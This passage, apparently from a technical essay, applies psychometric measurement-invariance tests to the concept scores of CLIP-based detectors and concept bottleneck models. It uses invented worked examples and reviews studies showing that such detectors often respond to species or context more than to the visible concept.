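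With concept scores, the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no, and a human label replaces the total on the other questions. Using human labels removes the need for anchors if the labels are right.

In this example with invented numbers, a "yellow crown" detector scores photographs from two cameras. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both cameras. A score above 0.23 counts as a yellow crown, which is a hit if the photograph has one and a false alarm if it doesn't. The last column shows what would happen if camera B had the same loading as camera A.

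| | Camera A | Camera B | Camera B with A's loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (average score without the concept) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loading | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Average score with the concept | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| False alarms | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Hits | 93.3% | 84.1% | 99.4% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average score of A's photographs without a yellow crown, but only 0.5 above the average for B's, so B has many more false alarms. The regression would estimate b₂ at about 0.02 and b₃ at about −0.03. With 25 photographs for each combination of camera and label, their standard errors would be about 0.006 and 0.008, so both estimates would typically be more than three standard errors from zero.

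AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Camera B's low loading reduces its AUC to 0.86. With A's loading, B's AUC rises to 0.98, the same as A's, but its false alarms stay at 30.9 percent. Adding 0.02 to every score from one camera doesn't change the order of that camera's photographs, so no metric based only on this order can reveal the shift. Pooling the two cameras' photographs helps little, because the pooled AUC is still 0.97 if each camera supplies half the photographs and half of each camera's birds have yellow crowns.

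The distinction between intercept and loading also matters when correcting the detector. If only the intercept differs, raising camera B's threshold to 0.25 gives it exactly A's rates of hits and false alarms. With B's original loading of 0.03, the same threshold lowers false alarms to 6.7 percent, but hits also fall to 50 percent. No threshold can match both of A's rates in that case, because the detector separates the two kinds of photograph less well for camera B.

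Real zero-shot scores can differ by more than an intercept shift of 0.02. *ConceptScope* (2025) pasted cut-out birds onto ocean or forest backgrounds, with 100 images of each. The average CLIP similarity to "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean and 0.252 with the forest.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof that perfect ranking can hide an intercept shift. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and define N the same way for another attribute. Suppose one score equals T and another equals T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Both rank every input with the concept above every input without it, so both have an AUC of 1, but the second also changes with N. If N indicates group membership, α is the difference in intercepts between the two groups.

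Klein then looked for this in concept detectors built on two language models. One set of detectors distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. Their training data paired surgeons with one gender and nurses with the other in 90 percent of cases, close to the natural rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, 65 detectors were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUC of 0.998. Klein had another language model change only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies. These edits moved the occupation score by 9 percent of the average gap between surgeons and nurses for some of the 65 detectors and by 42 percent for others. When Klein trained detectors on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the net shift mostly disappeared.

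Accuracy is no better a guide than AUC. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that detectors built to exploit spurious correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary ones.

Editing has an advantage over comparing two existing groups because each text serves as its own control, but it is hard to change only one thing. Another part of Klein's study added negations to product reviews or removed them. Two language models judged that 12 to 22 percent of the accepted edits had also changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text.

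*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a psychometric test for images that have no natural groups but vary in some quantity, such as blur. The test sorts the images by blur, subtracts the average error from each of the model's errors, and adds up the results in that order. If the errors are unrelated to blur, the running total stays fairly close to zero. If the model overrates blurred images, the total drifts away from zero. The test rejects invariance at the 5 percent level if the total's largest distance from zero, divided by √n times the standard deviation of the errors, exceeds 1.358, where n is the number of images. Repeating the test with squared errors checks whether the model is noisier at some levels of blur. When a test is significant, the data can be split where the total is furthest from zero and each part tested again, so the groups don't have to be chosen in advance.

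Debelak defines the error as prediction minus observed value. That doesn't work directly for CLIP, because a good score for a bird with a yellow crown might be 0.26 while the label is 1. The natural substitute is the error from regressing the score on the label.

### Without labels

If the images are unlabeled, several prompts can serve as the questions. For the yellow crown, they might be "a bird with a yellow crown", "a yellow-crowned bird", "a bird with yellow feathers on top of its head" and "a close-up of a bird whose crown is yellow". Each image gets a score for each prompt. The tests then work as in the extraversion example, except that the two groups are images from two cameras instead of students and retirees.

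Wording affects these scores considerably. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested nine models on 40,000 photographs with human-written captions. For one version of OpenAI's CLIP, paraphrasing a caption changed its similarity to the photograph by 0.008 on average. Replacing a color in the caption with a wrong one lowered the similarity by 0.015, but a wrong number lowered it by only 0.004, half the change caused by a harmless paraphrase. Across the nine models, the average effect of paraphrasing ranged from 0.005 to 0.058. In the two models with the largest effects, captions with a wrong detail scored higher on average than the correct ones.

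This isn't necessarily a failure of invariance. If a wording raises the score of every image by 0.01, the prompt's intercept in the factor model absorbs the change, and comparisons between cameras are unaffected. Invariance fails when the wording raises scores more for one camera than for the other. Lee averages the sizes of the changes, which doesn't separate these two cases.

Tests of a language model used as a detector need to vary more than the name of the concept. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small language models and varied the instructions, the answer-option symbols, the question wording and the description of the person the model was supposed to imitate. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the question did.

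A bigger problem is that the prompts share an image encoder. The factor model assumes that the errors on different questions are unrelated, which is already doubtful for people and much more so here. If v is the embedding of an image and tᵢ the embedding of prompt i, both scaled to length 1, then

score of prompt i = v · tᵢ

covariance of the scores of prompts i and j = tᵢᵀ Σ tⱼ

Σ is the table of covariances between the entries of the image embeddings, and the raised T means that tᵢ is written as a row. The second equation means that two prompts produce related scores if the images vary along directions that both prompts share, whatever those directions represent. They may represent yellow crowns or birds in general, since all four prompts mention a bird.

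If the image embeddings varied equally in every direction, the covariance between two prompts' scores would be a constant times tᵢ · tⱼ, the prompts' cosine similarity. Paraphrases would then seem to measure one construct very well, whatever the photographs showed. Psychologists deliberately do something similar in pseudo-factor analysis, which *semanticfa* (2026) describes. They run a factor analysis on the cosine similarities between the questions' embeddings, without collecting any responses. Grouping questions by similarity of meaning largely recovers the factors that established questionnaires were designed to measure. So four paraphrases may fit a one-factor model only because they have similar meanings.

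The shared encoder also makes the most important failure hard to detect. If camera B adds the same small vector d to the embedding of every photograph, the score of prompt i rises by about d · tᵢ, which is nearly the same for all four paraphrases. If each prompt has a loading of 0.06 and each score rises by 0.02, a model with equal intercepts fits perfectly by estimating that B's photographs have 0.02/0.06, or a third of a unit, more of the concept. The analyst would conclude that scalar invariance holds and that yellow crowns are more common in B's photographs, although the birds may be identical. A questionnaire has the same problem if retirees are more reluctant to agree with anything, but for prompts that share an encoder, this seems likely to be the normal case.

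One remedy is to use detectors of different kinds as the questions, such as two CLIP models from different developers and a network trained on labels. Their errors should be less alike, but they may also agree less about the concept. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different providers score companies' earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as uncertainty and political risk. The rank correlation between two models averaged only 0.52. Averaging the models' scores made the ranking of the calls more stable for most measures, but the level of the scores still depended on which models were included. Averaging several detectors therefore can't replace an intercept test, which checks score levels.

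Different detectors can also share errors, for example because they were trained on similar internet data. If an analyst has several prompts for each of several encoders, they can add a factor for each encoder to account for what the scores from its prompts share apart from the concept. These factors don't account for errors shared by all the encoders. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used 16 language models and three prompting strategies to rate transcripts, and separated the part of the error that changes with the model or prompt from the part that doesn't. If little of the error changes, switching to another model or prompt is unlikely to help much.

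If the concept is either present or absent, the distribution of scores offers another clue, because it should have two clumps. A detector that scores camera B's photographs too high moves both clumps up, whereas a larger share of yellow crowns makes the upper clump bigger. Latent class models, which assume that each case belongs to one of a few hidden types, could use this information. This only works if the clumps are far enough apart and have similar shapes for both cameras, and labeling a hundred photographs is probably easier than justifying those assumptions.

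### Objections

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, write that measurement invariance methods rely on statistical models such as confirmatory factor analysis and "cannot be applied directly" to neural networks. They were interested in all of a network's internal activations, most of which have no named construct to condition on. Concept scores do have one, and the regression needs only the scores and the labels, however the network computes the scores. The factor model's assumptions may still fail. Its formulas for means and covariances hold for a yes-or-no concept, but the usual χ² p-values assume normally distributed data, and a yes-or-no concept produces two clusters instead.

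Quiroga and colleagues call a function f invariant to a transformation t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. For example, a score is invariant to rotation if rotating an image never changes the score. When the groups differ by something one can do to an image, such as darkening it, one can score each image before and after. The concept stays the same, so any change in score comes from the detector. This catches the uniform shift that the factor model misses, without needing labels. Splitting the score change into intercept and loading still requires labels, because the average change is b₂ + b₃p, where p is the share of images with the concept. If the darkening hides the crown completely, a person could no longer judge it either, so it isn't clear that the score should stay the same.

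Tests on large samples can detect differences too small to matter, and this problem is worse here than in psychology because machine learning data sets are often much larger. In the invented example, suppose that camera B's intercept is only 0.001 higher than A's and that there are 10,000 photographs for each combination of camera and label. The difference would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, but it would raise the false alarm rate only from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. Whether that increase matters depends on what happens after a false alarm. It therefore makes sense to report the difference in intercepts, its uncertainty, and its effect on false alarms and hits at the threshold in use.

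A related problem is that testing many concepts produces false positives. Testing the intercept and loading of each of the 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model would take 224 tests, and about 11 would be significant at the 5 percent level even if the detector were perfectly invariant. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The study compared pairs of language models that stood in for survey respondents. After the correction, between 0 and 23 questions had significantly different loadings, depending on the pair and on the information the models received.

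The most serious objection to the labeled design is that the labels may be wrong, and more often in one group than in another. Suppose the detector treats both cameras identically, with an intercept of 0.20 and a loading of 0.06, and half of the birds have yellow crowns. Camera B's photographs are less sharp, so the people labeling them miss a fifth of the yellow crowns. As a result, one in six of B's photographs labeled "absent" shows a yellow crown. The labeling errors alone will change B's estimated intercept to 0.21 and its estimated loading to 0.05, and raise its apparent false alarm rate from 6.7 to 21 percent. Labels can also hide a detector's failure if the people and the detector make the same mistakes in the same group.

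For a concept such as "yellow crown", the remedy is to have several people examine a sample closely, or to find a better photograph of the same bird. For concepts such as "trustworthy", there may be no better evidence to find. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) discusses language models that infer attitudes from public consultations. People may say strategic things in public that they wouldn't say in a survey, so the gap between the model's measure and the survey may vary systematically with the country or the kind of stakeholder. Neither the consultations nor the survey can obviously be taken as the truth. One could treat the human label as another fallible question in the factor model, but that brings back the problem of anchors.

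Perhaps it is enough to compare hit and false-alarm rates between groups. If the label is a reliable yes or no, this is similar to an invariance test, because Meredith's condition then requires both rates to be the same in every group at every threshold. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychometricians Petersen and Novick considered equal error rates as a criterion in 1976, and machine learning researchers now call it "equalized odds". If only one threshold will ever be used and the labels are representative, comparing error rates at that threshold is enough to check whether errors are equally common.

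But equal error rates at one threshold don't guarantee equal error rates at another. Suppose a third camera has an intercept of 0.17, a loading of 0.12 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. At the threshold of 0.23, it has the same hit and false alarm rates as camera A. At 0.25, the third camera has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 2.3 percent, while camera A's rates are 69 percent and 0.6 percent. In a concept bottleneck model there is often no threshold, because the head multiplies the score itself by a weight. For an average bird with a yellow crown, the score would contribute 0.29 times the weight in a photograph from the third camera and 0.26 times the weight in one from camera A.

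*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It compares how closely ChatGPT's codes match human codes across gender and racial groups, but warns that consistent agreement across groups is different from psychometric fairness, which concerns whether scores mean the same thing for different groups.

### What researchers have tested so far

In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to differential item functioning in machine learning, although testing and machine learning had arrived at several identical definitions of fairness. They suggested comparing a feature's values across groups among cases with the same model output. For a concept bottleneck model, this would mean comparing "yellow crown" scores among photographs with the same label score. As with any matching on total scores, the weakness is that the label score is computed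 from the concept scores and so includes their errors.

*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) extends the psychometric definition to models that assess people, such as those that infer personality from social media posts or video interviews. A model has measurement bias if it gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same "ground truth", or if it is less accurate for one group. The ground truth is the score the model learned to predict, often from a questionnaire. It stands in for the construct, which can't be observed, and it can itself be wrong.

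Tay and colleagues describe several ways to check for this bias, each with a drawback. One can compare the groups' predictions at each level of the ground truth, but this requires many people at every level. Comparing the groups' average predictions requires fewer people, but if the loadings differ, errors at the top and bottom can cancel out and leave the averages equal. One can also compare accuracy, measured as a correlation, but it can be lower in a group just because its members differ less from one another. The last option is the labeled design described above, a regression of the predicted score on the ground truth with separate lines for each group. Unequal sample sizes and unequal variation within the groups can distort its conclusions too. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test a particular model.

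In *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Suk and Han (2023) define differential algorithmic functioning as a difference between groups in the chance of a decision when people have the same "fair attribute", meaning whatever may legitimately influence the decision. Like differential item functioning, it can be uniform or non-uniform. They test for it with the Mantel-Haenszel method, logistic regression and a third method that compares the groups' prediction errors.

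Suk and Han used data on 11,532 American kindergarten children. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used 60 facts about each child to predict whether the child would have to repeat the year. The algorithm recommended repeating if the predicted probability reached a threshold, and Suk and Han tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50. Their fair attribute was a single ability score computed from six test results in reading, mathematics and general knowledge.

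At every threshold, the share of children with a recommendation to repeat differed by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty, which could reflect differences in ability. But at thresholds up to 0.40, all the methods also found non-uniform differences by gender, race and ethnicity among children of equal ability. The methods disagreed about poverty. Above 0.40, there was no longer sufficient evidence of a difference among children of equal ability, and Suk and Han conclude that a threshold in this range can make the algorithm free of differential functioning. This conclusion seems a little generous, because few children in the sample repeated the year and a higher threshold selects even fewer, so the tests are less likely to detect a remaining difference.

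The same methods could test a thresholded concept detector, using the human label for the concept as the fair attribute. Suk and Han mention that replacing the fair attribute with the true outcome turns their method into a test of equal error rates. They also caution against repairing an algorithm by setting a different threshold for each group, because people may see that as unfair. This concern matters for groups such as genders but hardly applies to groups such as cameras.

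No published study appears to have run the full sequence of tests, from configural to strict invariance, on zero-shot concept scores. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) may come closest. It compares the average CLIP scores of images with and without a concept. The difference between these averages is the loading in the labeled design, and the paper finds cases where it is almost zero, which leaves hardly any loading to compare. The paper doesn't test whether loadings, intercepts and error variances are equal across groups.

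## Do zero-shot concept scores respond to the concept or to its usual context?

Zero-shot concept scores depend on both the concept and its context, which is everything that usually comes with the concept, including the background and the species of the animal. In several experiments, the context matters far more. CLIP's score for a part, such as a paw or a dome, can be almost the same whether or not the part is in the picture, as long as the picture shows the kind of thing that normally has it.

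Separating the two takes four kinds of picture. For a yellow crown, they could be:

| | Usual context | Unusual context |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | A yellow warbler with its yellow crown | A blue jay with a yellow crown |
| Concept absent | A yellow warbler with a gray crown | An ordinary blue jay |

A detector that responds to the crown scores the top row high and the bottom row low, while one that only recognizes yellow warblers scores the left column high and the right column low. The two detectors agree in the top left and bottom right cells, which contain almost all ordinary photographs, so testing on such photographs can't distinguish them. In the regression for labeled concept scores, the loading is the difference between the top and bottom cells of a column, and the difference in intercepts is the difference between the two bottom cells.

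Standard image collections can show an object mostly in one setting. *ConceptScope* reports that about 75 percent of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and 15 percent are underwater.

### The same class with and without the concept

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* has data for three of the four cells. Each test uses a concept, a class that normally has it and a class that never does. The classes are everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, architectural styles from MonumAI, and bird species from CUB. The concepts are parts, such as paws, arches and wings. The researchers drew random images for each cell, averaged their CLIP scores and repeated this ten times. The failure rate is how often, within the same class, images without the concept had a higher average score than images with the concept. The scores appear to be cosine similarities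 multiplied by 100.

| Images | Usual class, concept present | Usual class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

A coin flip would have a failure rate of 50 percent.

The paper calls this "concept hallucination" and does not discuss measurement invariance, but its numbers can be expressed in terms of the regression. The loading in the usual class is the first column minus the second: 0.07 for MonumAI, −0.03 for CUB and 0.17 for ImageNet. The difference in intercepts is the second column minus the third: 1.38, 2.88 and 4.36. An invariant detector would have the same average in the second and third columns, since both cover images without the concept. On ImageNet, belonging to the usual class raises the score about 25 times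 as much as the concept being visible.

These scores could still look excellent in an ordinary test, which mostly compares the first column with the third. If the spreads the paper gives with its averages are standard deviations across images, and the scores follow bell curves, the AUC for that comparison would be about 0.96 on ImageNet and 0.85 on CUB. Within the usual class, though, the paper reports AUCs of 0.495 and 0.485, no better than guessing.

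Framing is a confound, as the paper acknowledges. Images in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. The true loadings may therefore be larger than the table suggests, and some of the difference between classes may also come from framing. It seems unlikely that framing explains all 4.36 points on ImageNet, but matching the images on camera distance would make the test cleaner. The design also can't test whether the loading is the same in both classes, because it has no images of the other class with the concept.

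CLIP learned from captions, which rarely mention what a picture leaves out, so its training gave it little reason to distinguish a visible paw from an implied one. "Paw" is arguably a good description of a fox whose paws are out of frame, and a high score for it may be fine when searching a photo library. But a concept bottleneck model presents the score as a description of the image, and a person who checks it against the image will look for the paw.

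### Taking the context out of the score

The same paper proposes a fix called CHILI, which splits a CLIP score into one part due to the object and another due to its context. CHILI relies on the structure of CLIP's most common image encoder, which cuts an image into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from the patches. The final embedding is a sum of contributions from every layer, head and patch, plus a remainder. The concept score is therefore also a sum, and each head's share of it can be drawn as a heat map over the image.

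CHILI first filters out isolated patches with extreme values, a known artifact of this kind of network. It then compares each head's heat map with outlines of the concept in a set of training images. The overlap is the area that the heat map and the outline share, divided by the area that either of them covers. Each head gets a weight:

weight = average of (1 − e^(−α × overlap))

A head whose heat map never overlaps the outlines has a weight of 0, and α sets how quickly the weight approaches 1 as the overlap grows. The new concept score is the sum of only the filtered contributions, each multiplied by its head's weight.

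CLIP needs no retraining for this, but someone has to supply the outlines, so the method gives up part of what makes zero-shot scores attractive. The cost in label accuracy is small:

| Images | AUC within the usual class, before and after | Label accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550, 0.587 | 74.67%, 74.34% |
| CUB | 0.485, 0.533 | 65.05%, 64.90% |
| ImageNet | 0.495, 0.596 | 73.55%, 72.80% |

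The gain is also small. After the repair, a random image with the concept outscores a random image of the same class without it at most 60 percent of the time. The paper takes the tiny loss of accuracy on CUB as a sign that the model's decisions there depend mainly on the object. It seems at least as likely that accuracy held up because the repaired scores still reveal the species. A head that attends to the bird and not the branch gets a high weight, but it may be responding to the bird's overall appearance. CHILI removes context outside the object's outline more readily than information about the class.

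### A familiar attribute on the wrong bird

The remaining cell, at the top right, is for the concept in an unusual context. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) fills it with 38,400 generated images of birds, each with one attribute swapped. Making these images required a special method because image generators also depend on context. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, one generator produced an ordinary blue jay.

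Such generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Bader and colleagues generated two images at once from the same noise, using the prompt for the blue jay with a yellow crown and a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two noise predictions wherever these were similar. They reduced this averaging as the images took shape, so that the two finished separately, and discarded the second image. For harder attributes, such as a spotted breast, the second prompt named a species that has them.

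They then filtered the images in several rounds:

1. They kept the 33 species whose generated images a bird classifier always recognized, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model identified with at least 90 percent accuracy in CUB. This gave 1,485 pairings.
2. They generated 500 images per pairing and discarded those in which the question-answering model did not find the new attribute. They kept the 50 images it was most confident about and dropped pairings with too few good images, which left 831.
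3. Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that the volunteers clearly saw in fewer than 90 percent of images, along with individual pairings that had gone wrong.

The final set has 768 pairings of 33 species with 32 attributes. For the 17 attributes it shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts, people judged 98.9 percent of its labels correct. In CUB, only 57.5 percent of individual image annotations agreed with the species-wide labels for these attributes. The swap sometimes changed other parts of the bird too. For 6 of the 33 species, volunteers recognized the original bird in half the images or fewer. This matters little for testing whether a detector recognizes the new attribute.

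The next table shows how often several detectors reported the new attribute and how often they still reported the one it replaced. All of the detectors were trained on CUB's concept labels, so none is zero-shot. The last column shows their accuracy over all concepts on ordinary CUB test photographs.

| Detector | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
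|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues' model, independent training | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| The same, joint training | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent training, with labels for each image | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| A separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

(People agree with only 82.5 percent of the labels on ordinary photographs because those labels describe the species, while people describe the picture.)

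A detector that responded only to the picture would have 100 percent in the first column and 0 in the second, and one that responded only to the species would have the reverse. Koh and colleagues' original model falls between the two but reports the missing attribute more often than the visible one. In one example, for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it listed exactly the concepts that belong to blue jays, including a blue crown.

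The concept embedding model, which represents the presence and absence of each concept separately, has the best result, at 45.7 percent. The models with about 96 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs detect the new attribute less often and are much more likely to report the old one, so accuracy on CUB is a poor basis for choosing a detector here.

Bader and colleagues point out that all the models score below the 50 percent that random guessing would achieve. That comparison is a little harsh, because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a detector can do well in training by marking a concept absent whenever the evidence is unclear. The separate networks are an extreme case. They almost never report the new attribute, yet they get 79.4 percent of the labels right on ordinary photographs. The first two columns are therefore best read together, because a low number in the second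 may only mean that the detector rarely marks any concept present.

The swapped birds provide a hit rate for species that don't normally have the attribute. The rate for species that do can be estimated from ordinary photographs. On the 17 shared attributes, the independently trained model is right 95.9 percent of the time on these photographs, and the separate networks' accuracy of 78.3 percent suggests that about a fifth of the labels are "present". Even if all of the model's errors were misses, its hit rate would be around 80 percent. A fall from about 80 percent on ordinary photographs to 41 percent on the swapped birds, at the same true level of the concept, is a large failure of invariance.

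However, the swapped birds are both unusual and generated, and either property could have caused the fall. The second column suggests that the unusual combination matters, since errors caused by artificial images alone would not be expected to favor the original species' attribute. A better control would generate all four cells with the same method, including yellow warblers with yellow crowns and others with gray crowns. One could then estimate both loadings and both intercepts by using raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

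### How CLIP does on the swapped birds

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar image-text models, whose scores really are zero-shot. These scores have no natural threshold for "present", so each model instead compared the image with every option in a group, such as all the crown colors plus "none", and the option with the highest similarity counted as its answer. Random guessing would be right 9.3 percent of the time.

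The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute for 46.8 percent of images, and the larger of two OpenAI CLIP models did so for 45.5 percent. People chose it for 92.4 percent. EVA-CLIP's score can't be compared directly with the concept embedding model's similar 45.7 percent. EVA-CLIP chose among many options, and its score is five times the rate of guessing, while the concept embedding model's score comes from yes-or-no questions.

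The image-text models clearly respond to the attribute, but the species still biases them toward the one that was removed. The larger CLIP model chose the removed attribute about 27 percent of the time, nearly three times the rate expected from guessing. The lowest rate among the models was 18.3 percent.

This result looks better than the near-zero loadings for paws and domes. One reason may be that CLIP identifies colors more easily than it detects parts. Another is that the two tests compare different things. Choosing between "yellow crown" and "blue crown" compares two scores for one image, so anything about the image that raises both scores equally cancels out. The test with paws and domes compares scores for one concept across images, so such effects remain. A detector could therefore choose the right crown color every time and still fail scalar invariance. A concept bottleneck model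 depends on the second kind of comparison, because it applies the same weight to a concept's score in every image.

*ConceptScope* reports a more encouraging result for ordinary image classifiers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's image representations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It used these features to sort ImageNet's test images by whether the features essential to the class were strong or weak, and whether the typical context was strong or weak. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. Accuracy was higher for images with a strong object in a weak context than for the reverse, so the object seems to have mattered more than its surroundings. But this result concerns class labels, and a score for "sea turtle" may depend less on context than a score for one of its parts. The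 sorting also couldn't independently test CLIP's concept scores, because the features come from CLIP and may share its errors.

### Why a detector can do well without looking

Concept-based explanations assume that a network's concepts correspond to the right features of the input. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) say that the field has not rigorously validated this assumption, and they propose measures of whether a concept is present and in the right place. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason to doubt the assumption.

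Suppose a detector for "yellow crown" can't see the crown but knows other concepts, such as the color of the back. A clue is a value of one of these that makes a particular answer about the crown likely. If there are s clues, each present in at least a share β of the images and each right at least 1 − α of the time, then Raman and colleagues show that some detector using only these clues has an error rate of at most

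α + (1 − β)^s

With ten clues that each occur in 30 percent of images and are right 98 percent of the time, this is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 4.8 percent. The second term is the chance that no clue occurs if the clues are independent. Real clues overlap, since birds with yellow backs often have yellow bellies too, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. Even so, a detector could be about 95 percent accurate without using any information from the crown.

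The usual CUB labels make this even easier. Koh and colleagues' majority vote gives every image of a species the same labels, so a detector that recognizes the species perfectly can get every label right. Training on labels for each image removes this perfect match between species and labels. In the test with swapped birds, it reduced detections of the old attribute from 48.4 to 26.4 percent, but detections of the new one fell too.

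Raman and colleagues then blacked out parts of the image to test which parts affect a detector's score. If a detector for tail color uses the tail, covering the tail should change its score and covering the head should not. On CUB, covering the relevant part changed the scores of a standard concept bottleneck model by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. For the label-free version, which learns from CLIP's similarities, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. The gap was larger on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are whole objects such as bowls and spoons. There, the standard model's scores changed by 0.144 when the relevant object was covered and by 0.095 when an unrelated one was.

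The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret because covering a part should hardly affect the score of a concept that was already absent. If about a fifth of CUB's concepts are present in a typical image, even a perfect detector's scores would change by only about 0.2 on average. It is more informative to compare covering the right part with covering an unrelated part, and on CUB the scores change by almost the same amount in both cases.

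Raman and colleagues suggest that two newer designs, concept embedding models and a probabilistic variant, could solve the problem, partly because their scores change less when an unrelated part is covered. On CUB, though, the concept embedding model's scores changed about as much when the right part was covered (0.035) as when an unrelated part was (0.034), so this stability is no evidence that the model uses the right part. The probabilistic model's result on COCO is better evidence, since its scores changed three times as much when the right object was covered (0.024) as when an unrelated one was (0.008).

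Covering a part resembles moving from the top left cell of the table to the bottom left, so it gives some evidence about the loading but none about intercepts across species. The black patch itself may also disturb the network, although Raman and colleagues confirmed their results with patches of the average color.

Another of their measures is closer to an invariance test. It is the largest difference in a concept's score between two images that have the same true value for that concept but different values for the others. When the training data included half of the available combinations of concepts, the difference was 0.14 on CUB and COCO, and it tended to shrink as more combinations were added. This supports the idea that detectors rely on context when the training data rarely separate it from the concept. But measurement invariance allows chance differences between two images as long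 as the score distributions match, and this measure counts those differences as failures.

More varied training data may not stop detectors from relying on context. Raman and colleagues also made simple pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape in one place gave no information about the shape in another. All their networks learned to name the shapes perfectly. Yet changing only pixels outside a shape's area could move its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. The researchers searched for the most damaging pixels, which ordinary pictures are unlikely to contain, so these results don't show how often a detector goes wrong in practice.

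### Good labels from poor concepts

A model whose concept scores mostly follow the context can still predict labels well, so its users may not notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares models trained on human concept labels with models that get their concepts from image-text models. The tasks are to find a red pill-shaped object in computer-drawn scenes (Shapes3d), predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes (CelebA), and identify bird species (CUB). The paper measures how well the models predict labels with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

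| Task | Human concept labels (label quality, concept quality) | Label-free version (label quality, concept quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.31 |
| CelebA | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.69, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.25 |

The label-free model predicts labels about as well as the other one, with far worse concepts.

The paper defines the concept figures as the area under the ROC curve, the same AUC as before, averaged over the concepts. Guessing would then give 0.5, and CLIP's 0.25 would mean that it usually scores images without a concept higher than images with it. The paper doesn't explain why this would happen. The figures would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, for which guessing gives the share of images that have the concept. In Shapes3d, that share averages 5 out of 42, or 12 percent, because each scene has one floor color, one wall color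 and one color, size and shape of object. Whatever the explanation, it is safer to use the figures to compare models than to treat them as absolute levels. They also pool all the images, so they don't show whether a poor concept score is equally poor in every group.

Leakage partly explains the good labels, but the arithmetic of zero-shot scores also makes it easy to bypass the concepts. If v is an image's embedding and the rows of a table T are the embeddings of the prompts, the concept scores are T × v, and a linear head computes W × T × v. If v has 768 numbers, 768 prompts whose embeddings are linearly independent are enough for W × T to equal any linear classifier of v. The head can then do anything it could have done with the raw embedding, even if the prompts are random words. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem"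 that causes recent models to bypass the bottleneck entirely.

Even the concept labels can come from context. One model in the comparison learned from the answers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. According to the preprint version, LLaVA was given the image's class at the start of the prompt, then asked whether the image contains the concept. LLaVA could therefore answer that a bird has a yellow crown based on the species alone.

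Some concepts can't be seen in a photograph at all. In the comparison, every model used the same list of visible concepts, but the original versions of several models used lists from a language model. Their lists for bird photographs included "a loud, melodious song" and "loud, rasping voice". Scores for these concepts can only reflect what kind of bird the photograph seems to show.

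## Do concept scores mean the same thing for different groups of people?

Zero-shot concept scores often differ between groups of people in ways that the concept doesn't explain. CLIP gives generated faces different scores when only their race or gender changes, and a similar model for chest X-rays misses disease more often in women, young adults and Black patients. Few data sets record both the group and the true level of the concept, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences comes from faulty measurement.

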